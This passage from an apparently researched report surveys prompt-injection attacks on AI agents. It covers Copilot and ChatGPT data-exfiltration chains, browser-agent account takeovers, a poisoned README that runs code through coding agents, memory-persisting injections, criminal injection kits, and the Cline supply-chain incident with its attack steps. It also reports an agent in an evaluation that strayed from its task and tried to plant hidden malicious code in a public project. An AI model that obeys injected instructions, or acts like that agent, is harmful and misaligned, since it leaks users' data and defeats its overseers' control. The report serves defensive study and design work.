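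An agent can also leak data through a tool that seems only to read. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, targeted users who had connected the mode to Gmail and let it browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data, add the data to the attacker's web address, and visit that address, which sent the data to the attacker. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

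An inbox summariser therefore counts as unable to communicate externally only if nothing that handles its output can send data out, even minutes later. Plain text on a screen is almost the only output for which this is easy to check. Copilot, by contrast, gained the ability to render images, write files and run code, and according to Faisal's account of Cato's findings, each new ability became another way for data to leave.

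### What the patches changed

Microsoft almost certainly fixed ReLeak by blocking each chain's way of sending data out, and left the injection itself possible. All three chains began with an unread email that could steer Copilot. If the fix of 17 September had stopped emails from doing that, the other two chains would have stopped working the same day, but Microsoft had to close them separately in November, four days apart.

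The Bing relay supports this reading. Varonis described the relay publicly in June 2026, and Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated on 4 June, but some form of the relay still worked later that summer. Cato reported its own chain through Bing, along with the other two, between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft may have closed only the link that started SearchLeak, or only one form of the relay.

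Patching the routes through which data leaks is arguably still worthwhile. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses, and Varonis says removing any one of them would have stopped the attack. A vendor that runs the service can also fix it for every customer at once.

But the fixes took months. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. Reprompt took about five months to fix. Microsoft took at least 87 days after Cato's last report to close the Bing chain in ReLeak. Until the fixes were out, customers were protected mainly by the fact that nobody else had found, or at least used, the same attack.

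Customers could do little to protect themselves. Administrators can't patch or reconfigure the parts of Copilot that failed, as The Hacker News points out, but they can reduce the material that Copilot indexes, which limits what the next leak can expose. This helps because they don't have to predict how data will leak next, but it also makes Copilot less useful, since customers buy it to search that material.

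Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and gains from a gloomy assessment, but the attacks support it. More than a year later, the same team got in with the same kind of email and found three ways to get data out, compared with the one it had previously published.

### How far a demonstration can be trusted

A working attack on a live product is strong evidence for designers, because one counterexample refutes the claim that an assistant can't send data out.

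Varonis' report shows SearchLeak succeeding but gives no success rate. In the email attacks, the employee had to ask a question that brought up the attacker's message, and the model had to obey that message. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. So Copilot refused some attempts, and an attacker who sent one untested email would probably have less success than the published attack chains suggest. But criminals can use AI agents in the same way.

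Severity scores help security teams decide which flaws to fix first, but they don't measure how often an attack works. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could reach it and how much damage would follow. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw 7.5. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. It later raised its score for ReLeak's sandbox flaw from 7.4 to 8.6.

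The evidence on whether anyone has used these routes varies in quality. Microsoft's statements about EchoLeak and SearchLeak carry some weight because it runs the servers and can search their logs, though it also has an interest in the answer. Cato said of ReLeak on 3 December that it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. But Cato can't see most Copilot traffic, so its statement is closer to an absence of reported attacks than to a finding that there were none.

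A company would have trouble checking for these attacks itself. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on the company's computers. The same is true of ReLeak's file chain, because Microsoft's servers made the request after the conversation was over. Varonis recommends watching for suspicious Copilot links, which could catch SearchLeak but not an attack that arrives as ordinary mail and sends data out from the vendor's own data centre.

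Few criminals, if any, probably used these particular chains before Microsoft closed them, because each took a specialist team real effort to find and ordinary phishing takes less work. This is reassuring about 2025 and 2026 but less so about 2027, when finding such a chain should take less effort because AI agents can do more of the searching.

### Answers that leak nothing and still mislead

Aim Labs' EchoLeak email also contained an instruction not to refer to the email, and Copilot left the email out of its sources. The employee would have seen a normal answer with no sign that an outsider's message had shaped it.

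This part of the attack needed no exit, so closing every exit in the table would not stop it. Only the defences at the entry, such as Microsoft's classifier and the model's own training, could stop it, and they failed in EchoLeak and ReLeak.

An email can be fraudulent without containing an injection. If a fraudster writes that a supplier has changed its bank account, an accurate summary reports that the sender says so, and the reader can doubt the sender. An injected instruction can make the assistant present the new account as fact in its own answer, or leave out a colleague's warning about the fraud. The reader then loses the information that would have prompted doubt. Because an assistant like Copilot draws on several messages at once, the malicious email may also distort the answer to a question about another sender's email.

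Vendors' severity ratings tend to leave out the harm a false summary can do. Microsoft rated SearchLeak as causing a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, meaning no unauthorised changes to data, although the attacker had decided what Copilot searched for and displayed. That rating is defensible under the scoring rules because nothing in the mailbox changed. But a false summary does much the same damage as an altered email to someone who reads the summary instead of the mailbox.

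The software that retrieves the emails can easily provide part of the remedy by listing, beside the answer, every email it put into the prompt, with the sender's address. Because this list doesn't depend on what the model writes, instructions in a stranger's email can't remove that email from it. The reader would still have to look at the list and wonder why a stranger's email helped to answer a question about the company's leave policy.

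## Demonstrated attacks on browser, coding, customer-service and personal agents

Copilot works inside one company's mail and files. Other agents can shop in the user's name, run programs on a developer's computer or look up a customer's record, so the same kind of injected text can cause different kinds of damage.

### Browser agents: from one site to another

A browser agent reads web pages and can click, type and submit forms on them. It usually works in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank.

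Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents scripts on a page from reading data from another origin. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as https), host name and port number. The policy stops a hostile page in one tab from reading the mail in the next. But a browser agent can read both pages and carry text between them, and the policy doesn't block this because no script reads data from another origin.

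Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents in early 2026 (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). In their attack, the user asks the agent to summarize the attacker's page, which embeds a sensitive page from another site. Injected text makes the agent include the embedded page's contents in the summary and type it into a form that submits itself. This worked on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet could also read embedded pages from other sites, so a successful injection could exploit them in the same way. Many sites block embedding, which limits this version of the attack.

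Firefox's assistant was much safer by design because it received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise it. That limit holds whatever the model outputs. For the more capable agents, Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such leaks happen. The user first had the agent handle private data on one simulated site, such as a mailbox, then gave it an ordinary task on another site where an attacker had placed text. Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, copied the private data into the second site in about two-thirds of 150 runs, including 12 of the 15 where the data came from a mailbox. When Wang and colleagues removed the injected text, they observed no leaks of this kind.

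Those rates are far higher than those developers report for their newest models in browsers. The models differ, and three runs per pair of sites is a small sample. The task may also have made the attack easier, because the user had already asked the agent to write something on the attacker's page, so the attack only had to change what the agent wrote.

### What one email or comment can reach

In August 2026, the security vendor Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat conference. The most serious for an email user began with one malicious Gmail message. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes how the attacker used the message to take over the task when the user asked Claude in Chrome (also called Claude for Chrome) to summarise the inbox. The extension has a tool that runs code in any open page, so the attacker could act as the user on every site the agent visited.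 Zenity's researchers copied the user's mail, shared their entire Google Drive, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts.

The account takeovers used login codes from the mailbox, a danger SearchLeak had already raised. In these takeovers, the attacker requested the codes, and the agent watched Gmail for them and passed them on. An agent with access to email therefore has indirect access to most accounts that use that address, even those the user hasn't connected.

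Zenity reports that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Zenity's researchers told Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic classified the findings as "informative", and the flaws were still unpatched in August. Zenity sells protection for agents and gives no success rate. Newer Claude models resist injection better than those of last winter, so the same email might now fail more often, but each success is very harmful when the agent has a tool that runs code on any site.

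Another of Zenity's attacks needed only a comment under a post on X. A user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, and the comment led the agent to the attacker's page. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser and sent phishing messages to all of the victim's contacts. In a second version, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from pressing the final purchase button but not from spending money by other routes, so Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

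Patches to Comet had a similar weakness. Zenity had used a calendar invitation to make the agent read files on the victim's computer, and Perplexity then blocked addresses that point to local files. The researchers got past the block twice by writing such an address in a different form. They also got Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Edge to open developer tools running on the user's own machine. On Comet, this gave the attacker full control of the computer.

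Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, argues that these are "design choices, not vulnerabilities". In *PleaseFix* (2026), he complains that browser makers rely mainly on training the model to behave safely. That seems true of most of these products, though vendors do add hard limits after a report, as Perplexity did with its file block.

Agents don't reliably detect a harmful final step either. LayerX, another security vendor, built a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers and asked six browser agents to solve it. The last step took them to the user's logged-in GitHub account, and all six copied login credentials from it for the attacker. The credentials were in a test file, and the attack required the user to ask the agent to play the game. LayerX lists OpenAI's agent as fixed and Anthropic's patch as failed. Perplexity closed the report, and the other three makers never answered.

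Filters on incoming text can miss encrypted instructions. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a web page that contained them. When a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise the page, the model decrypted the instructions with its code tool and followed them, sending the user's chat history to the attacker. The design fault was that Grok treated its tool's output as more trustworthy than the page that supplied the input. Adversa AI reported the attack in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

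### Forged clicks and the July findings

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. One team, at Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome without giving the model any text to read.

The extension has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. A click on the claude.ai website starts a task, but the extension didn't check whether a person had clicked, so any other browser extension that could run a script on that site could forge the click. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but with "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran immediately.

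Manifold reported the fault to Anthropic on 21 May. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed that the fault was still there. Anthropic had not patched it by 14 July. The nine fixed tasks were part of the repair for an earlier flaw, which LayerX had demonstrated in the spring. Any extension could send Claude its own instructions, because Claude accepted everything that came from claude.ai without checking which program had sent it.

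Training against prompt injection gives no protection from a forged click, because the model receives what looks like the user's own request. The attacker can't choose the words of that request, so a forged click is not prompt injection in the usual sense. The fault appeared whichever Claude model the user chose. An attacker who had emailed the user an ordinary injection could also use a forged click to make Claude open the inbox, instead of waiting for the user to ask.

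GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the extension out of beta for all paid plans in late August. But David Kohlbrenner said "browser agents aren't ready for the public" in a statement quoted by Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*.

OpenAI's main advice to users has been to keep requests narrow. When it launched Atlas in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended using the logged-in mode only for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Atlas also has a watch mode, which is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites unless the user is looking at the tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, the agent kept working after he switched to another program.

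In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends extending the browser's same-origin policy to agents. This would stop a comment on X from reaching WhatsApp, but it would also hinder people who want an agent because it can work across sites.

### Coding agents: a review that runs the code

A coding agent reads source code, documentation and bug reports, and it runs commands to build and test software. It often runs on a developer's own computer, with access to the developer's passwords and keys. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, because most software depends on packages that other people publish.

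On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published an attack called Friendly Fire. They added a note suggesting a routine security check to a library's README file, the introductory document that comes with most software. The script for that check started a hidden program disguised as the compiled version of a harmless file. When someone asked Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to review the folder in autonomous mode, the agent ran the script, which started the hidden program on the developer's machine without an approval prompt. openmatter reports in *Industry Updates* that the same injection worked unchanged on both vendors' agents and on four models.

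The attack is hard to filter because its text is ordinary. Legitimate README files often tell people to run scripts, and running a project's checks is a sensible part of reviewing it. The design fault was that the agent ran unknown code on the machine holding the developer's files and keys. In an isolated container with no keys or network access, the hidden program would have had little to steal and could not have sent it anywhere.

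Friendly Fire also exploits a safety measure. A developer may ask an agent to check whether a package is malicious before installing it, and that request triggers the attack. A developer who only needed the code read could have used an agent that couldn't run anything.

Attackers may not need the developer to open a hostile project. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed in November 2026 that a browser extension with control of claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. The extension could be on a different machine signed in to the same Claude account, so an infected browser at home could reach a work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

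Coding agents pose a distinct risk because the harm can spread to people who have never used one. An attacker who controls a developer's machine may be able to change software that thousands of others install. Public projects also accept proposals from anyone. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that strayed from its task during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and tried to plant malicious code in a public project. The agent had worked out that an AI assistant helped run the project, and it wrote text that the assistant could read but people couldn't see.

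### Workspace and customer-service agents: other people's records

A workspace agent answers employees' questions from the company's documents, while a customer-service agent answers outsiders using the company's records about them. The people in those records usually had no say in whether an agent could read their information, and they can't switch the agent off.

Notion, a program for notes and company documents, added agents in September 2025. Schneier described a demonstration in which hidden text in a PDF made Notion's agent copy each client's name and annual revenue from a client list into a web address. The agent passed the address to its web search tool, which sent the data to the attacker's server. As in ShadowLeak, a tool that seemed only to read carried the data out. Outsiders can easily get a PDF into a company as an invoice, brochure or job application, though somebody then has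 to let the agent read it.

In July 2026, Zenity showed how an attacker could create an agent instead of hijacking an existing one. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents feature lets employees build agents by describing the task. Zenity put such a description in a ChatGPT link and disguised the link in an email as a time-saving template. The victim had to be logged in, have access to the feature and have connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Google Drive. The Decoder reports that one click then built and published the agent, which received new instructions from the attacker every five minutes. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also covers the attack.

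The link exploited the same weakness as SearchLeak, since ChatGPT treated text from a web address as the user's own request. But it did more lasting damage, because the agent kept working after the victim closed the page. The injected description also set every approval for reading, writing and deleting to "Never ask", and an approval rule gives no protection against injection if the model can switch it off. The victim saw no new consent screen because they had already authorised those connections for other purposes.

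In August 2025, Zenity (2025) announced attacks on customer-facing agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, and Salesforce's Einstein, which works with customer records. None of the attacks required any action by an employee. The source is a vendor's press release, which is good evidence that such attacks were possible but doesn't show how often they would work.

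Customer-service agents are the easiest for an attacker to reach, because companies invite strangers to write to them. If an injected ticket makes the agent include another customer's address or order history in its reply, the leak looks like ordinary service. The company can remove most of this risk by having its software, rather than the model, use the customer's login to decide which record the agent may open. That works for a question about a late parcel, but less well for a complaint that involves several accounts.

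### Personal agents: acting while nobody watches

OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and the open-source OpenClaw are personal agents that connect to many of a user's accounts and can act without being asked each time. Of the products available, they are the closest to an assistant that answers a user's email overnight.

When OpenAI's Stuckey earlier explained the risks of Atlas, he gave "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" as an example of an unsafe request, and considered it riskier than asking the agent to fill a shopping cart. A personal agent that looks after a mailbox has a similar standing request, and the user may also be asleep when a hostile email arrives.

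For someone choosing between these products, the list of actions that require approval therefore matters more than the vendor's general assurances. The list should include sending, paying, deleting and changing permissions. It also matters whether ordinary software enforces the list, because the Workspace Agents attack turned approvals off.

Researchers have tested OpenClaw most openly because anyone can run it. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), 38 researchers from Northeastern University, the Weizmann Institute and elsewhere set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, file storage, a chat server and the ability to run commands and schedule their own tasks. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for fourteen days, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. They documented ten kinds of vulnerability, according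 to Galileo Research (2026). Two weeks of ordinary use make the test more realistic than a benchmark, but six agents are too few to give reliable failure rates.

### Attacks that wait in memory

When an agent saves a stranger's text in its notes, malicious instructions in that text can affect later sessions, so the attacker has to succeed only once. Several research teams tested this in 2026.

The MemGhost attack, which Zhang and colleagues published on 6 July 2026, starts with a single email. The agent reads it and saves the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory files without telling the user. Forkast reports that the whole attack worked in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% of cases on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software. These rates are very high for models released this year. The researchers blame the structure of such agents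 more than any one model's training.

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that plants an instruction in an agent's memory. The instruction stays dormant until the user discusses money, health or identity with the agent, perhaps weeks later. The agent then sends that information to the attacker. A suspicious user who checked what the agent had read that day would find nothing wrong.

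ChatGPT had a comparable flaw. Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes that ChatGPT's memory is on by default and that its connectors reach services such as Gmail, Outlook and GitHub. Radware's researchers made an injection persist between sessions and spread from one victim to others. OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

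Attackers can do the same with anything an agent consults as a record of the past. One of Zenity's attacks used a single click to add false entries to the victim's browser history. Browser agents later treated these entries as facts about the user. Gemini deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The entries stay until the user clears the history.

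Some companies already plant memories in users' assistants for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) found numerous attempts to do this through links that fill in a prompt when clicked. The prompt tells the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, so that it will recommend the company later. These attempts had varying results. Biased shopping advice does less harm than stolen mail, but the user is unlikely to notice either.

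The common fault is that these agents save text without recording where it came from. An email from a stranger arrives marked as outside content, however weakly, but once the agent has rewritten it as a note, it looks like something the agent learned about its own user. Deleting the email no longer helps, and neither does a later patch that stops new injections, unless the vendor also removes the notes that older ones left behind. A safer design would not let the agent save anything as a fact about the user while it is reading a stranger's text. That would make the agent somewhat less convenient, since "remember my flight details from this email" is a reasonable request.

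### How the four classes compare

| Class | How an attacker places text | Worst outcome in these demonstrations | What the victim can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agents | Email, invitation, public comment or web page | Takeover of several accounts, or of the computer | Orders and settings, often; stolen mail, no |
| Coding agents | Published package or project that a developer opens | Attacker's program on the developer's machine | Keys and machine, by replacing them; stolen code, no |
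| Workspace and customer-service agents | Document, link or customer's message | Leaked client records, or a lasting agent under the attacker's control | Agent and its permissions, yes; leaked records, no |
| Personal agents | Any message to a connected account | Hidden instructions that persist across sessions | Memory, if the user finds the entry; anything already sent, no |

A successful attack on a coding agent probably does the most damage, because the attacker gets control of the developer's computer and possibly a way into other people's software. But the attacker must first get a developer to open a project that contains the attack, and isolated containers give developers a practical defence. Browser agents are nearly as dangerous when they can reach a mailbox, and they are far easier to attack, since a comment under a popular post may be enough. A logged-out mode like the one in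 Atlas would block most of these attacks on the user's accounts, but the agent couldn't do tasks that need those accounts.

Customer-service agents are the easiest to send text to, but a company can limit them more tightly than the others because it knows in advance what they have to do. An agent that answers questions about deliveries doesn't need to search the web or issue large refunds.

Personal agents are the hardest to make safe. Users want them to read messages from strangers, work across all their accounts, remember things, and act without supervision. Each restriction that helps protect the other classes of agent removes one of these features.

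## Attacks found in real use

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far, and EchoLeak and ReLeak have no known victims. But defenders have caught injections that attackers sent to real targets. Reports of these cases often don't distinguish between someone sending an injection, an agent obeying it, and harm following.

### Invoice fraud with instructions for an agent

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of fraudulent invoices for around $88,000 that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Most of the emails went to financial controllers. The sender posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's company, included a made-up earlier exchange, and mentioned a 10% discount that was about to expire.

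The attacker also hid an instruction in the emails by writing it in Unicode tag characters, which mail programs don't display but a model may be able to read. The instruction tells an agent to forward the email and its PDF to what looks like an accounts payable address at the same company.

This attack steals no data, and the forwarded email never leaves the company. Meta suggests limiting its Email-Bot to trusted recipients, among other measures, but that wouldn't stop this attack if colleagues count as trusted. The invoice would also be more convincing to accounts payable coming from the company's own financial controller than from a stranger.

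Sublime tried the email on several models. Some left out the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent does not mention any agent that forwarded the email or any company that paid.

### Phishing that also targets the summary

In October 2026 Barracuda, which sells email security, published its analysis of a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails more than a year earlier.

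Barracuda described an email campaign in which hidden instructions could make an assistant present a message as legitimate or urgent if the recipient had overlooked it. It also described an invoice email with hidden instructions to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, to the assistant's summary. The company didn't say how widespread the campaign was or what any assistant did in response.

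### Hidden text meant for spam filters

Most attackers who hide text for AI in their emails are trying to fool the software that scans incoming mail. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* covers an early case from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden instructions to classify the email as "benign". Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all of the injections Sublime was finding were attacks on security tools.

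Many of these emails contain no instructions to a model, though Bertiger and Wescott, also at Sublime, still call the technique prompt injection. They found one email padded with text from an Adidas newsletter and another with a passage from a romance novel, apparently to make a scanner treat them as ordinary mail. The kind of injection that makes headlines was less than 1% of the total. Wescott told IT Brew about a few dozen unique cases of the padding trick in one week, but added, "We did not see it work".

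Hidden characters are also poor evidence of what an attacker wanted. Microsoft (2026) searched email for injections written in the same tag characters that the October fraud used. An early version of the search picked up the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain those characters. Matches for the corrected search jumped on 9 February 2026, but those emails were phishing that used the characters to get past filters. The October evidence is better because the decoded text is plainly an instruction to an agent.

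### Injection tools for sale

In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were advertising injection tools on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. The email generator hides its instructions in white text on a white background. One PDF looked like a non-disclosure agreement but contained an instruction to send out every spreadsheet. The instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never read.

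The calendar tool seems the most dangerous for someone who uses an office assistant. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and the assistant may then read its agenda while summarising the week. In Proofpoint's example, the agenda contained instructions to upload data to a site the attacker controlled and then delete the instructions.

Proofpoint found people building and advertising these tools, but its findings don't show that buyers have stolen anything with them. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron said most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation (quoted in Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*).

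Researchers have also found injections on live websites. Proofpoint cites a scam page, found by Unit 42, with hidden prompts meant to get it past an AI ad reviewer. Particle News (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten injections in April, including one meant to delete files and one meant to trigger a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Google scanned the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. These reports show that attackers publish injections, but not that any agent has obeyed one.

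### The Cline incident

The best-documented attack on a working agent began on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. In December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the bug reports and requests posted there as "issues". Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with a GitHub account could start this second agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands. The software inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

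The sorting agent itself had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software, as Willison points out. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with the job that published a test version every night. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how an attacker could get from one to the other:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title makes the agent install a package, which runs the attacker's program.
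2. The program fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so GitHub deletes the genuine files.
3. The program stores altered files under the names that the nightly job expects.
4. The nightly job loads those files and runs the attacker's code, which can now copy the publishing credentials.

Khan, a security researcher, tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the injected instructions every time. Khan reported the fault to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times, but Cline didn't act. The test copy was public, and somebody else apparently found it.

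On 28 January, an account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own opened an issue in the real project, with an injection copied from Khan's tests in the title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue has since been deleted, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered it from a public archive of GitHub activity. From 31 January to 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that suggested to Khan that somebody had tampered with the cache.

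Khan published the fault on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong credential for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript software. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email claiming that stolen credentials still worked, and passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, somebody used the remaining npm credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It had one added line, which installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent.

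The release stayed up for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a security company that flagged it after 14 minutes, reports about 4,000 downloads. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a separate machine, but some were probably automated builds or repeat installations. Nobody has published the number of people affected. Some computers evidently installed OpenClaw, since Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

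Cline reports that no user data was stolen and says OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". The second claim understates the risk, because OpenClaw keeps running after the user removes Cline, and researchers have hijacked OpenClaw with a single email. Still, the attacker could have done much more harm by publishing malware with the same credential.

Cline's agent very likely obeyed the injection, though this is not directly proven. Cline's account describes what an attacker "could" do and includes no record of the agent's actions on 28 January. Before Bargury recovered the issue, Khan called the entry route unclear but thought the sorting agent was the most obvious one. The recovered issue, the failed jobs and the stolen credential are all consistent with the agent having obeyed the injection, and nobody has offered a better explanation.

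Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration rather than a criminal, because the added software was harmless and the same account had attacked a New Relic test project before. New Relic, a software company, had set up that project for people who hunt for security flaws.

Checking the sorting agent alone would have missed this route, as with Alhindi's team of invoice agents. Cline now describes what it built as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has stopped automated sorting for now and says any future version will have read access but won't be able to run commands.

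### What defenders can't see

| Case | Injection sent | Agent obeyed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud, October 2026 | Established | Not known | None reported |
| Phishing aimed at people and assistants, October 2026 | Established | Not known | None reported |
| Hidden text aimed at mail scanners, 2025–2026 | Established, often | Not in the emails Sublime caught | None reported |
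| Tools for sale, July 2026 | Not established, only advertised | Not known | None reported |
| Injections on live web pages, 2026 | Established | Not known | None reported |
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Established | Very likely | Established, but minor |

The middle column has gaps partly because of who collects the evidence. An email security company sees its own customers' mail, usually before any assistant reads it. Nobody learns what the assistant would have done with an injection that the company's filter stops, and the company doesn't count the injections its filter misses.

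Vendors that report attacks mostly find injections that are easy to recognise, such as invisible text or strange characters. In controlled tests, many successful attacks looked like ordinary office mail or part of a real invoice. Attacks written that way in real use would rarely appear in vendors' reports.

The companies that report these attacks also sell defenses against them. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* advertises the company's product and lists its report on the October fraud. This is a reason to be careful with a vendor's forecasts, but less so with the emails themselves, which anyone can decode. Sublime's researchers have also said that the headline attacks are rare and that they hadn't seen the padding trick work, and these statements deserve more weight because they don't help the company sell anything.

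The EchoLeak demonstration showed that a successful theft might leave little for a victim to find. Bargury could reconstruct the attack on Cline only because outsiders archive public activity on GitHub, and no such public archive exists for private mailboxes.

To recognise a prompt injection attack, a company would need its own record of what its agent read and what it did next. Underhill recommends logging both, but few organisations seem to do so. Without such a record, a company may misidentify the cause even when it discovers a loss. If an agent forwarded the $88,000 invoice and a clerk paid it, the company would probably report it as ordinary invoice fraud.

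### Whether the risk is overstated or only beginning

The small number of confirmed losses may mean that researchers and vendors have exaggerated the danger. More than three years after Greshake and colleagues described the attack, criminals still mostly target people. Proofpoint suspects that they have too little reason to change, because deceiving people still works so well. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that needed no prompt injection, in which the sender of more than a million emails impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for nearly $50,000. Prompt injection is even less attractive to criminals because current models resist it.

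The other possible explanation is that attackers have only begun, because until recently they had few agents to attack. Bertiger and Wescott predicted in spring 2026 that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes would stay rare until such agents became normal. If so, the lack of losses so far is due more to how few people used these agents than to how safe they are. The October fraud, about half a year later, targeted an agent that could forward mail. That single campaign fits the prediction but doesn't establish a trend.

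Proofpoint's point about incentives is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker can target people and agents with the same email. Adding hidden text to an email that is going out anyway takes almost no effort. Suppose a fraudster added an instruction to a million emails, one recipient in a hundred had an agent that could forward mail, and the instruction worked on 0.2% of those agents. About 20 agents would forward the invoice. Somebody would still have to pay it, but at $50,000 each, a few payments would far outweigh the extra effort.

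The first reading seems right about 2025 and 2026, when ordinary phishing was probably a much greater danger to someone using an email assistant than prompt injection. But that reading is a poor basis for deciding what to build now, because the period without reported losses had few capable agents and little logging. The attack on Cline came less than six weeks after its developers switched on the sorting agent.

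## Restricted designs, worked through for an email assistant

A developer who can't be sure that a model will resist a hostile email can still limit what the model can do after reading one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the rule that once an agent has read untrusted content, its design must make it "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. The rule also covers the agent's output, because an answer can leak data through a link or carry instructions to another agent that reads it later.

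The group, from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and elsewhere, doubts that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule. Such an agent has powerful tools, accepts any task and reads text written by strangers. Better models and better detection make attacks fail more often, but both rely on a model's judgment, and nobody can predict which text will fool it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can fool a model and still have no complete fix. Their claim covers only the current kind of language model, and the lower attack success rates of 2026 don't refute it.

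"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests building agents for particular applications instead of general-purpose agents, and describes six patterns for doing so. Each pattern reduces the agent's ability to handle arbitrary tasks.

### Six patterns and their costs

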